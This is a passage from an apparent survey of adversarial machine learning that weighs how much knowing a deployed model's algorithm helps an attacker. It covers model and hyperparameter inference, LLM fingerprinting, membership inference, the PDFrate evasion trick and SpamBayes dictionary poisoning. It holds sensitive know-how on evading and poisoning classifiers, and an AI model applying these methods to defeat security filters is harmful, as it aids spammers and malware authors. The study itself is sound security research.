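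An attacker needs to get all twelve attributes right to copy the training set-up exactly, but the average accuracy is 80.1% per attribute. If the errors were independent, the chance of this would be the product of the twelve accuracies, about 5%. The true chance is probably higher, because some attributes partly determine others, but most of these reconstructions would still contain at least one mistake.

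The attacker had to know a lot in advance, since all the networks shared one basic design, a few convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected ones, and all read digits from the same public collection. The attacker also needed enough computing power to train thousands of example networks, which took 40 days on one graphics processor even though the networks were tiny. For larger image classifiers, Oh and colleagues therefore used 19 public pretrained models from five groups of related architectures, such as ResNet and VGG, and predicted only the group. Their predictions were right 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% by chance. The group is close to what an attacker who has guessed "convolutional network" would want to find out next.

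Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, start from much more knowledge and recover one number very precisely. Many algorithms choose the parameters *w* that minimise

𝓛(*w*) = *L*(*w*) + *λR*(*w*)

where *L* measures the errors on the training data, *R* penalises large weights and the hyperparameter *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the slope of this sum is zero in every direction. An attacker who knows the data, the algorithm and the learned parameters can calculate the slopes of *L* and *R*, so *λ* is the only unknown left.

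In a model with two weights, 3 and 1.5, the slopes of *L* at those values might be −6 and −3. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, its slopes are twice the weights, 6 and 3. Both −6 + 6*λ* = 0 and −3 + 3*λ* = 0 then give *λ* = 1. Real models have many weights and slightly inexact minima, so Wang and Gong find the *λ* that best fits all the equations. For regression algorithms on real datasets, their relative error was below one part in ten thousand. If the parameters are secret, the attacker can first extract them with Tramèr and colleagues' method. Only this extraction step needs queries.

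The attack requires the algorithm as an input, so it can't replace a guess about the algorithm, but its equations could expose a wrong one. If the attacker in the example had assumed a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, both penalty slopes would be 1, and the equations would give *λ* = 6 and *λ* = 3. Since these values conflict, he would know that at least one of his assumptions is false. Wang and Gong didn't study this use, and few outsiders have the exact training data it requires. Their example of an attacker is a paying customer of a training service, who uploaded the data himself and wants to avoid paying for a repeated search for *λ*.

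### Identifying deployed language models

Recent work has moved from inferring the design of small classifiers to identifying commercial language models. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines fingerprinting as extracting a signature that distinguishes a model from others. A fingerprint arises from the model's ordinary behaviour, unlike a watermark, which a developer usually embeds on purpose. Much of the demand comes from customers who buy access through a reseller and want to check that they are getting the model they paid for, but an attacker could use the same methods.

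LLMmap resembles Oh and colleagues' metamodel. It trains a classifier on models' responses to knowledge questions, safety-related requests and inputs that mix languages, according to *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026). Model equality testing suits an attacker who already suspects a particular model. The attacker sends the same requests to the target and to a reference copy of the suspected model, then compares how often the two give each response.

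*One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that one-token answers can help identify a model. Asked to name a colour, for instance, one model might nearly always answer "blue" while another divides its answers among several colours. The study collected such answers from 165 models on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many developers' models. It assigned a model to the right lineage, meaning a developer's series of related models, 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Checking a claimed identity was easier. When the threshold was set so that false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, the error rate was 7.3% with all 40 test conditions and below 11% with eight conditions, or roughly a hundred queries.

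These error rates are low enough to make a plausible guess much firmer, but other fingerprints have been less reliable. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether the number of tokens a service counts in a prompt reveals which models are related. The method worked perfectly on the models used to develop it. On models held back for a final test, it reached a judgement in only half of the cases, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs. Matching counts are good evidence that two services split text into tokens and package requests in the same way, but unrelated models can do this too. More generally, methods that use only outputs are less reliable than those that inspect the weights, because a language model's outputs vary from one request to the next (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025).

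Even if the attacker identifies the model correctly, he learns only what has been published about its algorithm. He also gets the parameters if the model is open-weight, but he may learn little more than its name if it is closed. Identification helps him most when a model sold as proprietary is actually an open one. *One Token Is Enough* reports a possible example, in which a flagship model sold under a proprietary brand gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model.

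### Using the target's own training service

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* describes the attacker mentioned earlier, who uploads his own data to the service that trained the target. The models he gets back, which Reza Shokri and colleagues call shadow models, imitate the target. He knows which records he used to train each shadow model, so he can compare its outputs on those records with its outputs on new ones and train another model to recognise the difference. He then applies this model to the target's outputs to decide whether a given person's record was in the target's training data.

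Google and Amazon did not tell customers which algorithm had trained their models. But on models trained on 10,000 records of retail purchases, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% at Google and 74% at Amazon, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy against Google's models was still 90% when the attacker had no real purchase data and trained the shadow models on synthetic records.

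The method works only if the target's owner used a service that is open to others and the attacker knows which one. Even so, Shokri and colleagues point out that a service may choose the type of model to suit the uploaded data, so an attacker whose data look different could get a different kind of model. Google closed the service in question, its Prediction API, in 2018. The nearest equivalent today is probably a company that lets customers fine-tune its language models, since two customers' models built on the same base model will have most of its secret details in common.

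### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments allowed the attacker as many queries as he needed. A spammer who sent himself one test message every minute would need about six days for 9,000 queries and six months for 261,000. He could open more accounts, but the provider might retrain its filter before he finished, and Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of the current filter would help against a retrained one. For a criminal testing a bank's fraud model, every query is an attempted payment, and the bank may block the card after a few refusals. Confirming the family usually takes fewer queries than finding the best evasion, but even a hundred attempted payments would be a lot.

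Sending many queries also attracts attention. Nelson and colleagues note that attackers respond by spreading their queries over several accounts or sending them slowly, both of which take more effort. Unusual queries attract attention too. The optimised images that raised Oh and colleagues' accuracy to 80.1% don't look like handwritten digits, and a system that checks its inputs could notice them.

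Many systems return only a verdict, which makes every test harder. Oh and colleagues measured the effect by giving their metamodel less and less of each answer to the same kind of query, 100 ordinary images of digits:

| What the target returns for each image | Attributes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| A probability for every digit | 73.4% |
| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| The least likely digit only | 54.4% |
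| The most likely digit only | 39.5% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 34.9% |

Few systems report the least likely answer, so the realistic figure for a system that gives a single answer is 39.5%. That is hardly better than chance, because nearly all accurate classifiers recognise an ordinary 7 as a 7, whatever their design. An attacker can do better by designing one special image for each attribute. This raised the average to 52.7% using only the system's single answers, but such images are again easy to notice.

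An attacker who sees only the predicted labels can still copy a model, but needs more queries. For the simple logistic regressions in their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average with confidence values. With labels alone, they needed 827 to make a copy that agreed with the target on over 99% of inputs. Copying small neural networks from labels took 108,200 queries.

More basically, the attacker's list of candidates may not include the right answer. Oh and colleagues' metamodel for large image classifiers always outputs one of five groups of architectures, all convolutional, so it would have misidentified a vision transformer, which didn't yet exist, without any sign of error. If there is a 30% chance that the target lies outside the list, the chance of a correct identification falls from 90.4% to 0.7 × 90.4%, or about 63%. Extract-and-test is somewhat safer, because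 a poor fit under every assumption is a sign that something is missing. But this sign can be less clear when the target combines several models, since a copy that assumes boosted trees may fit fairly well even if boosted trees are only one part of the system.

Oh and colleagues found that the metamodel can still work when its training examples leave out some kinds of networks. When they trained it only on networks with two or three layers of each type and tested it on networks with four, it kept 80.7% of its advantage over chance on the other attributes. This is reassuring for an attacker who is wrong about a detail, but not for one who has the wrong family, because every network in the test followed the same basic plan.

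Poisoning attackers may also have to act before there is a model to query. Someone who plants images on the web for a future image recogniser can't query it yet, so he has to rely on his guess or on whatever its builders have disclosed. If the target is a system that retrains regularly, such as a spam filter, he can query the current version and hope that the provider keeps the same algorithm for the next one. If he knows that the builders will use a public training service, he can upload data with and without his planted examples and compare the resulting models to see how the hidden algorithm responds to the poison before the target exists.

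## What outsiders know about deployed systems

An attacker has to guess the learning algorithm or infer it from queries only if the builder has kept it private. Many builders describe their systems in research papers, patents or advertisements, and some publish the code. To test the claim that real attackers know the algorithm, we can therefore check what outsiders could find out about deployed systems, and then whether attackers seem to use that information.

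### What builders publish

Some developers distribute the trained model itself. Chrome's phishing detector runs partly on the user's computer, and Google has added a convolutional network that classifies images. A phisher can install Chrome, extract the network and test his pages on it as often as he likes without querying Google. Developers of open-weight language models put outsiders in a similar position. They release the parameters and usually describe the architecture, but rarely release the training data.

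An attacker learns less from open-source code if each user trains the model separately. Anyone can read the algorithm of SpamBayes, a free spam filter, but the weights depend on each user's mail. An open model can also be one part of a closed system. Gmail uses a small network called Magika to identify the type of an attachment and send it to a suitable scanner. Google released Magika in 2024, so an attacker can study the sorting step in detail but still has to guess how the scanners work.

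Other builders publish the method but keep the data secret, as with the commercial malware detector that Suciu and colleagues describe. It trains on data from the computers it protects, and it combines features known to outsiders, such as the system calls a program makes, with undisclosed ones, such as a score for the program's reputation. In Biggio and Roli's notation, the attacker knows much of the learning algorithm (*f*) and part of the feature set (*X*), but not the training data (*D*) or the trained parameters (*w*).

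Commercial developers sometimes name only the algorithm family. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said that the model was a transformer trained to predict the next token and then adjusted with human feedback, but it withheld the model's size and architectural details. Language-model developers' average score on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But the index covers data, computing power and use as well as design, so a low score doesn't mean that a developer has kept its algorithm secret.

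Systems whose builders disclose nothing are hard to document. Google, for example, hid the algorithm behind its Prediction API even from paying customers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) write in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that some machine learning systems are invisible to their users. An attacker may therefore not know there is a model to attack.

Even a published description of a system can omit which algorithms it uses. Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom are from industry, describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers. The early layers stop attacks that rely on volume, including those that send many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. A spammer who read this description would know how the system is arranged, but not which algorithm each layer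 uses. Most published attacks would also cover only part of the system. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 78 considered only deep learning.

Companies in the security industry tend to hide features rather than algorithms, according to Suciu and colleagues. This makes sense, because a malware author can learn what to change in his file from a list of features but not from the name of an algorithm. Grosse and colleagues likewise note that malware detectors encode their inputs in secret ways, which limits attackers. This gives some support to the claim that attackers know the algorithm, but it is only a tendency, and a company that hides its features may not have published everything else.

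### Reconstructing PDFrate

Outsiders can use published information to attack a deployed system. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, did this without inside information. They attacked PDFrate, a free online service developed by academic researchers that estimated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious.

PDFrate's developers had already disclosed most details of its algorithm. Their publications said that it used a random forest, named the software package and gave the main settings, which were 1,000 trees and 43 randomly chosen features considered at each split. They also described 135 of the 202 features. PDFrate offered three models trained on different data. The developers trained one of them on 10,000 files from a public collection called Contagio and published a list identifying each file. The attackers did not have the trained trees or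 descriptions of the other 67 features.

Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own code to calculate the 135 features and checked its output against the information PDFrate returned for test files. Then they trained a random forest on the Contagio files. Its scores were similar to PDFrate's, despite the missing features and the randomness of the training.

Šrndić and Laskov also needed a way to change a malicious file without breaking it. PDF readers start at the end of a file, where a short trailer gives the location of a table of the file's contents, and then jump straight to that table. PDFrate instead searched all the bytes from beginning to end, so text inserted between the table and the trailer changed the features without affecting the reader. For example, if a file contained the keyword "obj" five times, inserting "obj obj" raised PDFrate's count to seven. With this trick, they could set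 35 features freely and increase another 33, together about a third of the total.

They tested the attack on 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data. PDFrate had originally given 97 of them a score of 100%. The simulated attacker always knew the 135 features. If he didn't know the training data, he used a substitute collection of the same size, with malicious files from a virus-scanning site and presumably harmless ones from web searches. If he didn't know the algorithm, he trained a support vector machine instead of a random forest.

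Šrndić and Laskov used two methods. In a mimicry attack, they changed a malicious file to match the feature values of a harmless one as closely as they could. They tried this with 30 harmless files and submitted whichever version did best against the local model. The second method followed the support vector machine's gradient towards lower scores while keeping the file similar to real harmless ones. This method doesn't work on a random forest, whose output changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The table gives the more successful method at each level of knowledge.

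| Known besides the features | Local model | Method | Median PDFrate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Support vector machine, substitute data | Gradient | About 33% |
| Algorithm | Random forest, substitute data | Mimicry | 37% |
| Training data | Support vector machine, original data | Gradient | About 29% |
| Algorithm and training data | Random forest, original data | Mimicry | 28% |

PDFrate reported a score and let users choose the threshold. If a user had blocked every file that scored above 50%, at least three quarters of the files would still have got through at every level in the table.

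The attack in the second row did worse, even though the attacker knew the algorithm, because the researchers switched methods. An attacker who knew about the random forest could still have trained a support vector machine and got the score down to about 33%, so knowing the algorithm didn't improve his best attack. When both attackers used mimicry on substitute data, knowing the algorithm lowered the median from about 42% to 37%. Having the training data helped more, and it also let the attacker predict his success. With the right algorithm but substitute data, his local forest gave the modified files a median of 18%, half of what they got from PDFrate. With the original data, the local median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%.

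Šrndić and Laskov conclude that the algorithm and the training data are "helpful but not crucial", because an attacker can approximate both, and that the features matter most. Their experiments support the point about the algorithm better than the claim about features, because they never tested an attacker who lacked the features. They knew of no technique for attacking without them. A later attack on PDFrate, by other researchers, needed no substitute for the algorithm. It made random changes to malicious files and searched for versions that the classifier accepted, and it succeeded with all 500 files in the test.

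PDFrate was also an unusually easy target. Šrndić and Laskov chose it partly because its developers had documented it well and did not regularly retrain it, and they say the features of more prominent malware detectors were either unknown or much harder to control. Public training data are also rare. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 6.6% of respondents said that outsiders could get their training data. The case therefore shows that an outsider can know a deployed system's algorithm down to its hyperparameters, but outsiders will have less information about most commercial systems.

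### What attackers do

Criminals may not bother to rebuild a classifier, even when they could. At a 2022 research seminar on machine learning security, several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". To check this, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no attacks that used gradients or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model).

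*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* uses data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which went to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small part of the rest and found decades-old evasion techniques. The paper's companion website has screenshots of 100 such pages.

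*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024) tested phishing detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of well-known brands, using about 450,000 real phishing sites, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some attackers removed the logo, which left a logo-based detector with nothing to match. Others altered it, for example by writing "facebook" in capitals and in a different font. Anyone who does this on purpose must suspect that logos are among the detector's features, but doesn't need to know which algorithm compares them.

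Successful phishers may not be thinking about the classifier at all. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every automatic check. Most belonged to small campaigns, which give automated systems little data to learn from. The attackers had also usually registered their domains long before sending the emails. Neither precaution depends on the filter's learning algorithm.

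Contests are a rare chance to observe people who are definitely trying to beat a model. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. They could query the detector but not inspect it. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-place team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so the winners may have needed fewer queries because they took more time. A criminal paid by results might well prefer to be fast, and the number of queries alone would be a poor measure of his effort.

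*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors. It says that real attackers can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that such systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. It describes blind changes to the traffic as more practical, since they require neither queries nor knowledge of the model. Its statement that nobody has found a real gradient attack comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it is not independent confirmation.

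A sophisticated attack would be hard to recognise in any of this evidence. Incident reports usually don't record how the attacker designed the input. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any page classified as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

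An attacker who doesn't use gradients may still know the learning algorithm. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the most successful version, instead of calculating which bytes to change. He could do this whether or not he knew that the detector was a neural network. Similarly, a phisher who removes a logo because he has read about the detector's design produces the same page as one who removes it on a hunch. The evidence suggests that attackers seldom need detailed knowledge of the algorithm, but it can't show how many have it.

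### What practitioners report

People who build AI systems are better placed to say what outsiders can get. In the spring and summer of 2023, Grosse and colleagues recruited 271 respondents through social media, professional contacts and online communities. They used an anonymous questionnaire to ask each respondent what third parties could see or change in one of their projects. They then compared the answers with what six common types of attack require.

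In the survey, 7.7% of respondents said that their model was publicly available, and 75.5% said that outsiders had no access to it. An evasion attack with full knowledge of the model requires both access to the model and the ability to submit inputs, and 4.1% of the systems met both conditions. When access to the model wasn't required, 34.6% of the systems qualified. Attacks that assume the trained parameters are public therefore apply to few of these systems.

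Outsiders often couldn't make up for this with queries. In 36.5% of cases they could send none, and in nearly 16% they could send fewer than 100. About as many respondents set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, although 8 of the 11 black-box evasion papers with a finite query count in the comparison needed that many. For many real systems, an attacker would have too few queries, or none, to identify the algorithm by the methods tested in laboratories.

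However, the survey measured access to models and data, not knowledge of the algorithm. The 7.7% is roughly a minimum for such knowledge, because someone who has a model can generally tell what kind it is. The true share is higher if any other builders have described their systems in a paper or an advertisement, but the survey can't show by how much. Respondents could also report only the channels they knew about, so the answers leave out leaks. The figures have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

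Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders significantly less access to their models. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model, the application or the industry may matter more, which may help explain why disclosure varies so much. If the same is true of the algorithm, whether an attacker can look it up will depend largely on decisions the builder made for reasons other than security, such as attracting customers.

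### Does the insider objection apply to the algorithm?

The survey's low figures for access to trained models fit an objection by David Miller and colleagues in *Adversarial Learning*, a critical review from 2017. They criticise earlier attacks on spam filters, image classifiers and speech recognisers for assuming full knowledge of the classifier, including its learned parameters. They accept that assumption only when the attacker is an insider or the classifier is public, and they expect public classifiers to be used outside security.

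An attacker may not know the learning algorithm behind a deployed system. The owner of a security system, such as one that checks fingerprints before opening a door, has no incentive to publicise many of its details. Working them out by probing the classifier may take too many queries, especially for documents and images with tens of thousands of features.

The objection is largely right about trained models, but it doesn't account for public classifiers in security products. For example, phishers outside Google can obtain Chrome's phishing detector.

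It is much more realistic to assume that an attacker knows the algorithm than that they also know the model's parameters. Recovering the parameters of a large model may take an impractical number of queries, but an attacker can often guess the type of algorithm from the application or read about it. A company can attract customers by advertising that its malware detector uses deep learning, and its researchers may want to publish their methods, but it would gain little from publishing the weights. A bank or government agency that buys the detector has no reason to reveal the algorithm or the weights, but it can't stop the vendor from advertising the algorithm.

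Insiders also make it harder to keep the algorithm secret than the trained model. A former bank employee could easily remember that the bank's fraud model used boosted trees, and this might still be true years later. He couldn't remember the thresholds in hundreds of trees, and they would change anyway when the bank retrained the model. Contractors and the vendor's staff may also know the algorithm without having had access to the bank's trained model.

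Miller and colleagues' point about incentives is a stronger argument against assuming that an attacker knows the algorithm in detail than against assuming they know its general type. An advertisement that mentions deep learning doesn't give the number of layers or the learning rate. PDFrate's developers published their settings because they were describing a research system to other researchers. A company selling a malware detector would have less reason to publish its settings, and its customers are unlikely to ask for them.

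## How much knowing the algorithm helps an attack

An attacker who knows the learning algorithm can predict how a model will react to a changed input or to planted training data. An attacker who guesses the wrong algorithm may still succeed, because different algorithms often produce models that make the same mistakes. Knowing the algorithm raises the success rate much more for some attacks than for others.

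### What an attacker can work out

Take a spammer whose message scores +5.0 on a Naive Bayes filter. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam, so with base-2 logarithms the filter puts the odds at 2⁵, or 32 to 1. Because Naive Bayes treats words as independent, each word simply adds its own weight to the score. The spammer has a list of harmless words with a weight of −0.8 each, which means that they are about 1.7 times as common in ordinary mail as in spam. Six of them bring the score down to

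5.0 − 6 × 0.8 = 0.2

so the message still goes to the spam folder. A seventh brings it to −0.6, and the message reaches the inbox.

The spammer can do this sum only because he knows that the weights add up. He also knows that any seven words from the list are enough. The algorithm alone doesn't give him the weights, but he can estimate them from spam and ordinary mail he has collected. If his estimates are poor, he can add twenty words instead of seven. The extra words do him little harm, so a rough idea of the algorithm is nearly as useful to him as an exact one. An attacker who has to keep an altered picture looking unchanged has less room for error.

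In other cases an attack that works on one algorithm has little effect on another. The virus detector Polygraph combines two learners, and Huang and colleagues describe a different poisoning attack on each. One learner looks for features that the known viruses have in common and flags traffic that contains all of them. An attacker can put some meaningless features into his first viruses, wait until the learner includes them in its description, and leave them out of later viruses, which then no longer match. The other learner resembles Naive Bayes, so leaving out a few features would only lower the score. The attack on this learner adds features of harmless traffic to the viruses, so the detector starts to block harmless traffic that has them.

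### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues designed a poisoning attack around the way SpamBayes treats words. The attacker wants the filter to block so much ordinary mail that its owner switches it off, which would let all his advertisements through. He sends emails that each contain an entire dictionary. The owner regularly retrains the filter on incoming mail and correctly labels these emails as spam, so the attacker doesn't need to insert false labels into the training data.

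SpamBayes first gives each word *w* a raw score

*P*(*w*) = *S*(*w*) / (*S*(*w*) + *H*(*w*))

where *S*(*w*) is the share of spam that contains the word and *H*(*w*) is the share of ordinary mail that does. It then moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value *x*:

*f*(*w*) = (*s* × *x* + *N*(*w*) × *P*(*w*)) / (*s* + *N*(*w*))

Here *N*(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *s* controls the strength of the adjustment.

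Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 ordinary ones, with *s* at 1 and *x* at 0.5. The word "plumber" has appeared in two ordinary messages and no spam, so its raw score is 0 and its adjusted score is 0.17. Then 101 dictionary emails arrive. The word is now in 2% of spam but 0.04% of ordinary mail, and its adjusted score rises to 0.98. A common word's score changes much less. If "meeting" was in 1,000 ordinary messages and 100 spam messages, the same attack raises its score only from 0.09 to 0.16.

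The attack works because most words are rare. Huang and colleagues explain that any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next email, but the email will probably contain several rare words. An attacker who poisons all of them can therefore affect nearly every message.

Nelson and colleagues derived the attack from two properties of the formulas. Adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. Adding words can therefore only help the attacker, so the ideal attack email would contain every word that the victim's correspondents might use, which a dictionary approximates in practice.

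Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. One version used the 98,568 words of an English dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of online discussions. They also simulated the ideal attack. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training data, every version reduced the filter's accuracy so much that they thought most users would gain nothing from keeping it. The words from online discussions did more damage than the dictionary because they included slang and common misspellings.

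The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because the attack emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, those with the discussion words contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. An owner might well notice such emails, or exclude very long messages from training.

The attacker needed to know that the filter scores words separately and retrains on new mail, but he didn't need to know its exact algorithm. Someone who mistook SpamBayes for plain Naive Bayes would have sent the same dictionary, because words contribute separately in Naive Bayes too. BogoFilter, another free filter, and the learned part of SpamAssassin used the same underlying method as SpamBayes, so the same knowledge applied to them, although SpamAssassin also used other kinds of filtering.

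### Attacks built on the wrong model

The spammer's dictionary attack is crude, so it can work even if he is wrong about the details. More precise attacks may depend on those details, and Suciu and colleagues tested how much. Their FAIL model describes an attacker by the features he knows, the algorithm he uses for his surrogate, the training instances he has, and his leverage, meaning which features he can change. They weakened the attacker along one of these dimensions at a time and tried his attacks on the real target.

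One set of experiments tested an evasion attack on a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. The attack changes the pixels that most increase the score of the attacker's chosen label. It succeeded 80% of the time when the attacker used the target network itself, 10% when the attacker used a surrogate with one fewer hidden layer, and 20% when the surrogate instead had half as many neurons in its fully connected layer.

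The other experiments used StingRay, a poisoning attack that Suciu and colleagues designed to make a model misclassify one chosen input. Suppose the attacker wants a malicious Android app to get past a malware detector. He takes harmless apps that resemble it, adds a few of its features, such as a request for permission to read the user's contacts, and gets the modified apps into the training data. They are still harmless, so the detector's owner will probably label them that way, and the detector learns to associate the added features with safe apps. The attacker keeps adding apps until his surrogate misclassifies the malicious one or he reaches a limit of 425 apps, half a percent of the training data.

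The version for photographs works on the same principle. The attacker makes small changes to the pixels of up to 64 correctly labelled images so that one of the network's hidden layers produces similar numbers for them and for the target image.

| What the attacker lacked | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, photographs | Poisoning, Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Details of the algorithm | 10–20% | 65–67% | 33–35% |
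| Some or all of the training data | 18–19% | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| Some of the features | 3–7% | 63–71% | 3–12% |

Each percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded on the target. A poisoning attempt counts as a success only if it had first worked on the surrogate, because otherwise the attacker would not have gone ahead.

The attacker who succeeded 80% of the time had the target's exact parameters as well as its architecture, so the fall from 80% to 10% in the first column doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the architecture. Attackers with the right architecture but incomplete training data succeeded only 18% or 19% of the time, because their surrogates had learned different parameters. A fair test would need a surrogate with the right architecture and all the training data, but from a separate training run, and the experiments didn't include one. The nearest available comparison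 is between 18–19% with the right architecture, 10% with the wrong number of layers, and 20% with the wrong width. This suggests that knowing the number of layers adds eight or nine points and knowing their width adds none. Each experiment consisted of 100 attacks, so even the larger difference could be partly due to chance.

A wrong surrogate can also give the attacker false confidence. When the surrogate had one layer too few, 99% of his attacks worked on it, but only a tenth of them worked on the target. He would soon notice this if he could query the target, but with just one chance, he would go ahead with an attack that was very likely to fail.

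For photographs, poisoning worked about as well whatever knowledge the attacker lacked. Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping the architecture secret would not make the system significantly more resistant. This comparison is fairer than the one for evasion because the order of the training images changed with each run, so even the fully informed attacker could not predict the poisoned model exactly.

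The Android results lie between these two. The detector used a linear support vector machine. An attacker who trained a different linear model succeeded in 33% of attempts, and one who used the right algorithm with the wrong hyperparameters succeeded in 35%, compared with 50% for the fully informed attacker. Much of this gap came from attacks that would have worked on the real detector, but that the attacker never launched because they failed on his surrogate. If he had launched every attack, the rates would have been 42% and 48%. The surrogate with the wrong hyperparameters penalized large weights more strongly than the real detector did, which probably made the surrogate harder to poison and the attacker too pessimistic.

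### Why some attacks transfer better than others

In all of these experiments the attacker's surrogate came from the same family of algorithm as the target, either convolutional networks or linear models. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested what happens to a poisoning attack when the family is wrong. They used logistic regression, Adaline (an older linear method) and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. One dataset consisted of emails, and the other recorded the behaviour of ordinary programs and of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The attacker copied training examples, switched their labels and then adjusted their features to cause as many errors as possible.

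An attacker who knew everything about an email filter and controlled 15% of its training data could raise the error rate to about 30% for either linear learner and about 25% for the neural network. Poison designed for one linear learner did almost the same damage to the other, and less but still noticeable damage to the neural network. Poison designed for the neural network was much less effective against the linear learners.

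So wrongly guessing that a filter is a neural network weakens an attack more than wrongly guessing that it is linear. On this evidence, an attacker who can't tell which it is should design his poison for a linear filter. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) also identifies the surrogate's complexity as one of the two main factors in whether an attack transfers, for both evasion and poisoning. A likely explanation is that a flexible model has more quirks of its own, and an attack that exploits a quirk of the surrogate will fail on a target that doesn't share it.

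The other factor is how vulnerable the target is to begin with. The neural network in the email experiment made fewer errors than the linear learners even when the attacker knew everything about it, so a wrong guess about the algorithm does not fully explain the weaker effect of transferred poison. Comparing the transferred attack with one designed for the same target shows how much the wrong guess mattered. The experiments used only 100 training examples each, so the exact percentages would probably be different for a real filter.

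The results of experiments on evasion conflict more sharply. Nicolas Papernot and others had earlier tested the same kind of attack that Suciu and colleagues used on digits. They reported success rates above 80% and found that the surrogate's architecture made no difference. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the training data. In the earlier work, the attacker expanded his training set with deliberately chosen examples instead of random ones, which made his surrogate match the target more closely. If this explanation is right, an attacker who doesn't know the architecture can compensate by copying the target's behaviour more closely.

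Results also depend on which inputs the researchers choose to attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker full knowledge of a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, and of its training data. The attacker tried to make the network misclassify particular photographs by planting altered images amounting to 1% of the training set. For a sample of 100 photographs of planes, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. The success rate was 47% when the researchers selected the planes that the network had recognised most consistently during training, and 94% when they selected those it had recognised least consistently.

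This 47-point gap is larger than most of the losses from missing knowledge in the table. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about transfer just because one attacked easier photographs.

An attack's success also depends on the amount of poison. For photographs of dogs, Xu and colleagues found success rates of 96% on the hardest images and 99% on the easiest when the attacker could replace 1% of the training data. These rates fell to 26% and 66% when the attacker could replace only 0.1%. An attacker with enough poison to succeed nearly every time may succeed even with a poor surrogate, in which case an experiment will show little benefit from knowing the algorithm.

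This may help explain why missing knowledge weakened StingRay's attack on photographs so little. Xu and colleagues say that poisoning through a surrogate suffers "a severe performance drop", and cite a 2021 comparison of several attacks. But the StingRay surrogates closely resembled the target, and the attacker had unusual control over training. The target network had already been trained on clean images and was then updated in batches of 32, of which the attacker could supply 4, 16 or all 32. An attacker who can only put images on the web and hope that a developer collects them has much less influence, so a wrong guess would probably weaken his attack more.

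### Compared with knowing the features or the data

For the Android detector, knowing the features mattered most. An attacker whose surrogate used 60% of the features succeeded in 12% of attempts, and one with 20% of the features succeeded in 3%. Both did far worse than the attackers who were wrong about the algorithm, even though more than three-quarters of their attacks had worked on their own surrogates. This supports the security companies that hide their features instead of their algorithms. Training data mattered second most, ahead of the algorithm, as in the attack on PDFrate.

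The order is different for photographs, where an attacker who could not see the edges of the images did about as well as one who could. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, and the important object is usually near the middle. A permission that an Android app requests may have no such substitute among the other features.

However, these comparisons have no common scale. Hiding 40% of a detector's features is a much bigger change than using the wrong hyperparameters. If the attacker had lacked only a few features but trained a neural network instead of a linear model, knowing the algorithm might have mattered more.

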